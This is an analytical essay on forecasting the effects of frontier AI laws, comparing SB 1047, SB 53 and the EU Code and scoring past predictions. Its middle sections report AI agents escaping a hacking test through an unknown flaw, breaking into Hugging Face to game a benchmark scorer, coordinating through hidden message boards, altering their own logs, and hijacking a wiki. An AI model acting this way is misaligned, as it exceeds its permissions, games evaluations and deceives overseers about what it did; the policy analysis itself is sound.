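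Casper and colleagues' answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient, for example, is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these help produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 candidates, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting shutdown procedures.

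The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 article asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, was later a lead writer of the California Report, which recommends several of the same process rules as Casper and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is about when a state knows enough to forbid something, such as the release of a dangerous model, and neither side has named a finding that would settle it.

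### Four ways to rely less on prediction

Disclosure is the mildest of the four. If a registration law covers too many companies, some of them fill in forms unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues consider this burden negligible, and they are probably right about registration. Independent risk assessment, which is also on their list, is a heavier burden, and CCIA predicted that the EU Code would create a shortage of qualified assessors.

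Lawmakers who rely on disclosure still have to predict what information people will need, whether companies will report it honestly, whether anyone will act on it, and how companies will respond to the requirement. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because a court may later see the documents. A duty to publish risk assessments prevents a company from hiding the ones it has made, but the company might test less if it can choose which assessments to make.

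A legislature can instead write duties that begin when a model shows a specified capability. Such a law doesn't depend on whether Amodei was right to expect serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. Companies already use such triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

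A capability trigger replaces a forecast of timing with a measurement, but somebody must still choose the capability and trust the test. Bommasani and colleagues cite new evidence that models can often distinguish evaluations from real use, so a test could miss a danger that appears later in real use. The trigger must also come early enough for the company to respond.

Compute thresholds go out of date, so a legislature can let an agency revise them. Soon after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computation. Companies were also starting to shift computation from training models to running them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended having a way to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. They suggested using training computation, if at all, as a first filter to find companies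 that deserve a closer look.

If officials can revise a threshold, lawmakers don't have to predict which models will be dangerous in five years, only that officials will notice in time when different models become dangerous and will use their power well. Companies also find it harder to plan if an agency can bring them under a law after they have begun training a model.

An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, ends a law on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. This limits how long a mistaken law can do harm, and it forces a review. To set the date, lawmakers have to predict how long it will take to learn whether the law works. A useful law could also lapse because the legislature is deadlocked, and a company that expects it to lapse might put off spending money on compliance.

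### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written, on 29 September 2025. The table compares the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, with the bill Newsom vetoed. The last column gives a 2024 prediction or complaint that each change addresses, though either may not have caused the change.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | What the change answered |
|---|---|---|---|
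| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of training computation | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Andreessen Horowitz: many start-ups soon covered |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Kept | – |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; summaries of risk assessments published | Encina Advisors: developers unable to affirm that models are safe |
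| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Dropped | Li: programmers avoid models that someone else can delete |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped | Anthropic: audits and state guidance produce rigid rules |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anthropic: too little time to report |
| Changing the threshold | State agency decides | State agency advises the legislature | Critics: an agency could widen the law |
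| Penalty | Up to 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | Li and Lofgren: liability makes developers hold back |

SB 53 also kept whistleblower protections, though only for employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. It kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which depends on funding from the legislature. CalCompute would help universities that lack computing power, but it would not help them with the loss of open models that Li had predicted.

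In Casper and colleagues' terms, California dropped the main substantive rule, the ban on release, and kept many of the process rules. Neither the state nor the company now has to decide how much risk is too much. A company must publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it applies safeguards, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own plan. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

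SB 53 does not solve the problem Newsom predicted, that smaller models might become as dangerous as the largest. It uses the same computation threshold as SB 1047 and imposes only basic duties on developers with less revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, pointing to DeepSeek. The California Chamber of Commerce repeated that warning in a joint letter with CCIA and another trade group, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted. The legislature addressed this in a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

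SB 53 includes a casualty figure, which SB 1047 lacked. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This gives forecasters most of a resolution criterion for predicting whether such an event will happen.

An earlier draft was stronger. In July 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set out amendments requiring yearly independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September, Wiener had removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns. He had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from January 2027, so every revision will need a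 new law, which the industry can oppose.

The California Report had described its approach as "trust but verify", but these changes removed much of the verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

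Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and that without it they might face growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete. If so, the law requires little new safety work from these companies and mainly helps by keeping them from doing less. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

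### Choosing what to report is also a forecast

A law that makes companies report important events has to define those events before lawmakers know what will go wrong. As a partial solution, Bommasani and colleagues proposed defining an incident by the harm done, so that officials can learn about dangers whose causes nobody foresaw. They advised starting with a short list of reportable events, so that serious reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and extending it as reports come in.

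Incident reporting works well for harms that are frequent and small at first. For a catastrophe, the useful reports are about near misses, and a definition of "incident" based on harm leaves most of those out. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required a company to report any theft of a model's weights, and the first time a model reached one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under the law as signed, a company must report a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and it doesn't have to report that a model has reached a threshold. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and kept it for later use, the theft alone would not oblige the company to tell the state.

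Loss of control over a model likewise counts only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In effect, the legislature predicted that California could do without most other early warnings.

By November 2026 that prediction looked doubtful. Ziosi and colleagues write that models had by then exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If such a break-in injured nobody and fell short of a catastrophe, SB 53 would require a report only when it also involved the sort of deception the law describes. They defend SB 53 as a critical first step but want California to make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. Their lead writer, Scott Singer,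 was also a lead writer of the California Report, so the criticism comes from someone with reason to want the approach to succeed.

Extending the list as reports come in may not fix the problem, because companies don't have to report events that aren't on it. Members of the public can report incidents, but the state's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of an incident.

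Requiring too many kinds of incident to be reported does less harm than requiring too few. Companies would write some unnecessary reports and officials would spend time reading them, but a state that asks for too little may miss the only warning it gets. Bommasani and colleagues' worry about trivial reports is a good reason to leave out minor faults, but thefts of frontier model weights are unlikely to be common enough to overwhelm officials.

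## Which predictions have come true

SB 1047 never took effect, so forecasts of what it would cost or prevent as law cannot be checked. Two other sets of rules offer partial evidence. SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026, but it lacks the clauses that SB 1047's opponents feared most, including the ban on releasing dangerous models. The EU Code is closer to SB 1047, since its signatories accept outside evaluation and report serious incidents. But signing it is voluntary, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026.

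The table gives each of the main predictions the fairest resolution criterion that its wording allows.

| Who | Prediction | What would count as coming true | What happened | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encina Advisors, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 drives companies or engineers out of California | More departures with the bill than without it | Veto | No, void |
| Li, Lofgren | SB 1047 makes developers hold back open models | Fewer open releases with the bill than without it | Veto | No, void |
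| Bengio | SB 1047 does not hamper start-ups | As many start-ups with the bill as without it | Veto | No, void |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Covered models at least triple by August 2025 | A count of models above the bill's thresholds in 2024 and 2025 | Companies need not publish the figures | In principle, from estimates |
| Anthropic | Potential for serious misuse, perhaps between August 2025 and August 2027 | Tests or events that show a model could do serious damage | OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 | Partly; true for cyberattacks on a fair reading |
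| Wiener | The veto leaves people less safe | Fewer or milder incidents with the bill than without it | Incidents occurred without the bill | No, the counterfactual is unknown |
| Newsom | Smaller models may become as dangerous as the largest | He gave no date or measure | The July 2026 agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models | No |
| CCIA | Companies are reluctant to sign the Code unless the drafting improves | Few signatures | 21 companies had signed all of it by September 2026 | Weakly; looks false, but the text changed |
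| Kaplan (Meta) | The Code throttles frontier AI in Europe | Longer delays than under the AI Act alone | The best-known delays came before the Code | Not as worded |
| Torchio and Goodger | Outside evaluation becomes the norm | Outsiders evaluate most new frontier models before release | Companies have begun to publish the information needed | Yes, by counting |
| Caroli and Uuk | No fines before August 2026 | No fine before that month | The power to fine began on 2 August 2026 | Yes, true |

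Caroli and Uuk's correct prediction took little skill, because the AI Act itself fixed the date. Two of the other predictions could still be settled by counting. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, which will help to test Torchio and Goodger's prediction. The law does not require anyone to publish a model's training computation, so a test of Andreessen Horowitz's prediction has to rely on estimates. It also needs a corrected starting count, because the firm counted models using the fine-tuning threshold instead of the higher threshold for new models. If no model had passed that higher threshold by August 2024, the starting count was zero and could not triple.

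### Business in California

According to the veto message, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. In May 2026, the state counted 33 of the top 50 private AI companies, according to Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026). A change of one company is too small to matter, and the press release doesn't name the list or its year, so the count may have been made before SB 53 took effect. Both figures also leave out public companies such as Google and Meta. At most, they suggest that young AI companies did not leave California in large numbers.

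Investment would be a better measure, because investors can redirect money faster than companies can move offices. Encina Advisors reported that Bay Area start-ups received 52.6 percent of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2023, which provides a baseline. A later figure would be comparable only if it used the same definition of an AI start-up and the same boundaries for the Bay Area. But one very large funding round for OpenAI or Anthropic could still raise the region's share while dozens of small companies moved to Texas, so testing the opponents' warnings about start-ups requires counting companies as well as investment.

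OpenAI had warned that differing state laws would hold companies back. New York and Illinois have since followed California with laws similar to SB 53. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco in July 2026. Progress did not visibly slow in SB 53's first year, when, as Ziosi and colleagues write, AI made striking advances in fields from mathematics to coding. This is some evidence against the view that any state law on frontier models would do serious damage, though progress might have been faster without SB 53. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, since a company that accepts having to publish a safety plan might still have moved to avoid a ban on its main product.

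The cost of complying with SB 53 is hard to establish because it isn't clear who complies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this and blamed ambiguous wording in its own safety framework. Low spending on SB 53 could therefore mean either that the law is cheap to follow or that a company isn't following it.

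### Delayed releases in Europe

Apple and Meta announced that they would withhold AI products from Europe about a year before the Commission published the Code, so the Code cannot have caused those delays. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features there, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. A month later Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, which it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. At the time, Meta and regulators were disputing whether privacy law allowed it to train its models on Europeans' posts. Lofgren cited Meta's decision as a warning about SB 1047.

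These cases show that a test of Kaplan's prediction would have to separate the Code's effect from other causes of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average gap between a new model's American and European releases was 40 days before July 2025 and has been 60 days since. Kaplan could not attribute all of the additional 20 days to the Code, because the AI Act's own duties began in August 2025 and privacy and competition law continued to apply. Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that refused would remove some of these influences. But Meta is the main company that refused, and it differs from the signatories in many ways, including its reliance on open models and on data from its social networks.

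A company's stated reason for delaying a product is useful evidence but not proof. A company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it for the delay, and doing so is less embarrassing than admitting that the product isn't ready. A company that depends on regulators' goodwill has a reason to avoid blaming the law. A confident verdict on Kaplan's prediction would require a withheld model, a clause of the Code that made the model difficult to release, and a reason to think that the Act alone would have permitted its release.

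### The break-in at Hugging Face

More direct evidence about the safety predictions came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it had never intended to release.

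The test environment had no direct internet connection. Its only link to the outside was an internal service that let agents install software packages from public collections. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to escape, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. From there they used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and its production database.

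METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers. OpenAI had at first believed that they wanted the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a file-sharing system that they had turned into a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some altered the logs of their own actions.

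The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, concerned that its own data might be affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. It later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

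The break-in at Hugging Face came 23 months after Amodei wrote that the potential for serious misuse might be one to three years away. Nobody had told the agents to attack, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense, but models that can do this unasked could presumably do it for a criminal who had got past their safeguards. OpenAI concluded that the capabilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". Amodei's forecast has done well on cyberattacks, although its vague wording made it easier to satisfy. The break-in is not evidence about biological weapons, the other risk he warned about.

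Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong." He has a good case against critics who called loss of control science fiction, but a weaker one against NetChoice, which called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". Those harms were mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and no deaths or losses on that scale have been linked to the break-in.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

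At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so Snow's answer is clearly correct for them. The harm requirement was deliberate. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

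The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, is less clear. The statute's exception, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so an agent that falsified its logs during the test was doing something the test was not meant to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

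OpenAI would still have had two good arguments against reporting. The agents were mainly trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, which may not count as one of the developer's controls. For the clause to apply, their deception must also have made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is debatable. The detailed findings about the altered logs came out on 26 August, two weeks after Snow testified, so the state may have judged the incident without the facts most relevant to the clause.

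SB 53 does cover internal testing in other ways. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI had foreseen this kind of escape.

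### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right about the duty to report. The agents acted on their own and exposed a critical failure of controls. The bill counted both as safety incidents if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the definition in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has no exception for evaluations.

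The bill might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. It applied only to models above its thresholds for computation and cost, though GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype very probably exceeded them. OpenAI could also have argued that a break-in that Hugging Face quickly stopped did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. A cautious company would probably have reported it anyway, since the agents had shown that they could get out of a test and into another company's production systems.

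The report would have been due within 72 hours. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, so California would have learned almost nothing more from a duty to report the break-in itself.

Events before the attack on Hugging Face are a better argument for the bill. The agents' activities leading up to it began in May, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity then. SB 1047's reporting period began when a developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred. If OpenAI's staff knew that much in May, the Attorney General would have heard two months before the attack and could have asked questions or sought a court order. Whether they knew is disputed, and Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, calls it "an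 open question".

An audit would have been a less reliable safeguard. The yearly audits would have begun in 2026, so OpenAI's first might have come before or after July, and the state's binding rules for auditors weren't due until January 2027. An auditor was supposed to assess the developer's internal controls, and might well have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring would not alert anyone when agents misbehaved during a test, a failure OpenAI's own account describes. OpenAI could have fixed that without knowing about the flaw in another company's software, which was unknown at the time and which no auditor could have been expected to find.

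An audit would have had a clearer advantage after the event. METR and Redwood Research got access because OpenAI chose to give it, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. SB 1047 would have entitled an auditor to the unredacted material needed to judge both.

The shutdown duty would have made the least difference. OpenAI could already turn the models off, and it deactivated the prototype after the incident. It did not do so during the attack because it did not know about it. SB 1047 required developers to describe the conditions under which they would shut a model down, but a condition such as "if agents reach the internet" would have helped only if some alarm detected that they had.

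The bill's strictest rule banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". A lawyer might argue that a hacking test with the filters off and inadequate monitoring was not reasonable, but a court would have considered that only afterwards. That left only the general duty of care as a means of prevention. Its penalties were larger than SB 53's, and fear of them might have led OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely.

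When the break-in happened, OpenAI already had a published safety framework and had signed the EU Code, whose safety chapter covers much of the same ground as SB 1047. Neither prevented the break-in, which is some evidence against expecting too much from SB 1047. A defender of the bill can reply that California's maximum penalty was small and that the EU could not yet fine anyone. Calvin told Mission Local that mandatory audits and additional duties could have helped prevent such incidents. That is plausible, but the audits and the main civil penalties would not have begun until January 2026, about six months before the break-in.

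### What the EU required and how it responded

Under the AI Act, a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code's safety chapter adds deadlines, including one that gives signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. For the attack on Hugging Face, that deadline would have been 25 July.

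Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes his remark. The blog post came out a day after OpenAI identified its agents, so his complaint is stronger as an objection to how the EU found out than to how long it took. An official report has to describe how the company will correct the problem, whereas a company can choose what to put in a blog post.

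Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack. The EU has a stronger claim based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. If a future escape involves only unreleased models, the company may not have to report it to the EU, even though a company's unreleased models can be its most capable.

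The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Code's chairs had wanted a safety unit of 100. They had also wanted a channel for whistleblowers, and they got one.

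On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler represents such companies in Europe and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

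In October, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about specific incidents, as reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

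Reporting of two other incidents has been uneven. OpenAI filed an official report after its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

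Even so, the EU's rules have produced at least one official report about an incident that, according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover. They also gave officials the power to demand more information when a company's voluntary account was inadequate. This supports the prediction that the European rules would make companies more open about failures, but not yet the stronger prediction that the Code would make their practices safer. That would require evidence that a company changed its testing or security because of the Code or an AI Office request, and OpenAI had begun changing both before the first requests went out.

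### Were smaller models as dangerous?

Newsom predicted in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might become at least as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. The attack on Hugging Face fits the opposite view, that the covered models are more dangerous. A prototype more capable than OpenAI's flagship led the attack, and both were general models of the kind SB 1047 was written for. The other escapes KQED describes also involved frontier models, including an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

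These cases are a biased sample. KQED reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from their tests, and noted that other developers' silence doesn't mean they had nothing to disclose. SB 53 adds to the bias because it encourages, but doesn't require, reports about models below its threshold. A small developer might never notice that its model had broken into someone's server, and even if it noticed, SB 53 wouldn't require it to tell the state.

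Evidence from biology supports Newsom better. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The largest of these models took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fiftieth of SB 1047's threshold. The work shows that a specialised model far below the threshold can do something relevant to biological weapons that a law based on training computation would miss. Such viruses are harmless to people, and the scientists had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, so the work does not show that a small model is as dangerous as the largest ones.

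DeepSeek's R1, which needed less computation for its level of performance, also supports Newsom's prediction. But the best models kept improving too, so a small model that matches last year's leader may still be well behind this year's. Newsom's prediction compared small models with large ones, so improvement in small models cannot confirm it without a measurement of the gap between the two.

Newsom had also warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which is such a law. In its most visible failure so far, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law covered OpenAI but defined an incident too narrowly, so the failure had nothing to do with small models.

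## How accurately the effects of a law can be predicted

Nobody can score most of the predictions about SB 1047 and the Code, but economists have compared what officials expected from older laws with what happened. Their results give some idea of how much a careful forecaster could have told Newsom or the Code's drafters.

### What companies spend on compliance

American agencies have to estimate the cost of a major rule before they adopt it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official estimates for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of the same rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

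The 1999 working-paper version of Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* covers 25 rules. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within its stated margin of error or within 25 percent of the estimate. By that standard, five estimates of total cost were accurate, 12 were too high and two were too low. There was too little evidence to judge the other six.

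Technical progress explains part of the overestimation. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, some in the industry expected to pay as much as $1,500 for each ton they removed. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Scrubbers worked better than engineers had assumed, and old boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal. Harrington and colleagues also mention that officials thought a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but three died because the farmers adapted.

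Other overestimates of cost had less encouraging causes. Steel companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply, which also reduced the rule's benefits. The same could happen with SB 53, since a leading California legislator doubted in 2026 that anyone was complying with it. Agencies sometimes published the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. They also tended to soften rules at the last minute without updating their cost estimates. The Encina study of SB 1047 similarly predates the bill's main amendments.

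The federal environmental and workplace safety agencies did better on the cost of removing each unit of pollution or protecting each worker, which they overestimated about as often as they underestimated. Most of their errors were in estimating how much pollution there was to begin with and how much of it the rule would remove. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs in six cases out of seven. Seven cases is a small sample, but four of the 25 rules were Californian.

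Past overestimates of regulatory costs don't show that the opponents of SB 1047 were probably exaggerating by some known factor. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own estimates because companies may overstate costs on purpose. An older study they describe did find that industry overestimated somewhat more than the government, though its data were crude. More importantly, official estimates include equipment and running costs but leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation. Li, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz mostly warned about those omitted costs, so the agencies' record of overestimating is little help in judging their warnings.

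A forecaster of frontier AI laws would have had one advantage over the environmental agency, because the Code's chairs expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies, few enough to interview them all. The cost per company would have been hard to predict, because neither SB 1047 nor the Code specified how much safety work was enough.

### Measured harm from the EU's data protection law

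The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best available test of the omitted costs. When the European Commission proposed it in 2012, it expected a single set of rules to save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in paperwork. The Commission did not forecast how the law would affect the supply of new products.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law had caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. In the following quarters, developers launched half as many new apps as before. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the loss was less serious than it sounds. The fall in new apps probably mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance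 which launch will become popular. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people got from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

Investors also reacted to the GDPR. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American companies, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6 percent. Some investors may have moved their money from European companies to American ones. If so, the comparison overstates the total loss, because it counts that money as both a European fall and an American rise, but Europe still lost the investment.

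The technology industry's warnings about regulation are not always false. Wiener was right that California's privacy law had produced no visible exodus of companies. But most of the harm that economists found in Europe came from apps that developers never launched and deals that investors never made, which a count of departing companies would have missed.

The GDPR is only partly comparable to SB 1047. The GDPR applied to any business that handled Europeans' personal data, including a student with a free app, while SB 1047 exempted developers that spent less than its cost thresholds on computation. Given the European results, a fair forecaster in 2024 would have looked for hidden losses among small companies, and then asked how a law that exempted most of them could cause such losses. One plausible answer would have been that small companies would have fewer open models to build on.

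### Where the €31 billion came from

Three years before the argument over SB 1047, there was a dispute over the cost of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students or sorts job applicants. The dispute did not concern the Act's later rules for general-purpose models. Both sides used the same data, but their cost figures differed more than tenfold.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) contains the original estimate, made for the European Commission by a team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The team assumed a hypothetical average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They then estimated what a company would spend each year to meet each of the proposed rules, which covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight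 and accuracy. The total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of that development cost.

They then scaled this up to the European market, assuming that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. They deducted work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate, which by 2025 reduced the cost by about 36 percent. They estimated that compliance would cost between €347 million and €726 million in 2025, depending on how fast the market grew.

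In the summer of 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, published a very different estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* predicted that the act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. CEPS's reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), objected that Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment in Europe and had deducted nothing for what companies were already doing.

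The arithmetic supports CEPS's claim. Renda and colleagues give a yearly cost, assuming that the rules cover every AI system and that companies were doing none of the required work already. On their faster growth path, the costs for 2021 to 2025 total €31.3 billion. The table shows how that total shrinks as the two assumptions change.

| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Cost 2021–25, nothing deducted | Cost 2021–25, existing practice deducted |
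|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35 percent | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 25 percent | €7.8 billion | €6.1 billion |
| 10 percent | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Assuming that 10 percent of systems are covered instead of 100 percent divides the cost by ten, while deducting existing practice divides it by only about 1.3. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from the assumed share of systems covered. The same kind of error about quantities misled the American agencies.

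Mueller agreed that the share of AI systems classed as high-risk was decisive. "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk," he said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He told Tech Monitor that the Commission's figure of 10 percent was arbitrary and that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed. His objection to the 10 percent was reasonable, since Renda and colleagues had assumed it rather than measured it. But 35 percent would give at most €11 billion over five years, about a third of his headline figure. It is also too high as a share of AI systems, because it counts whole sectors, such as education and health, in which only certain uses are high-risk.

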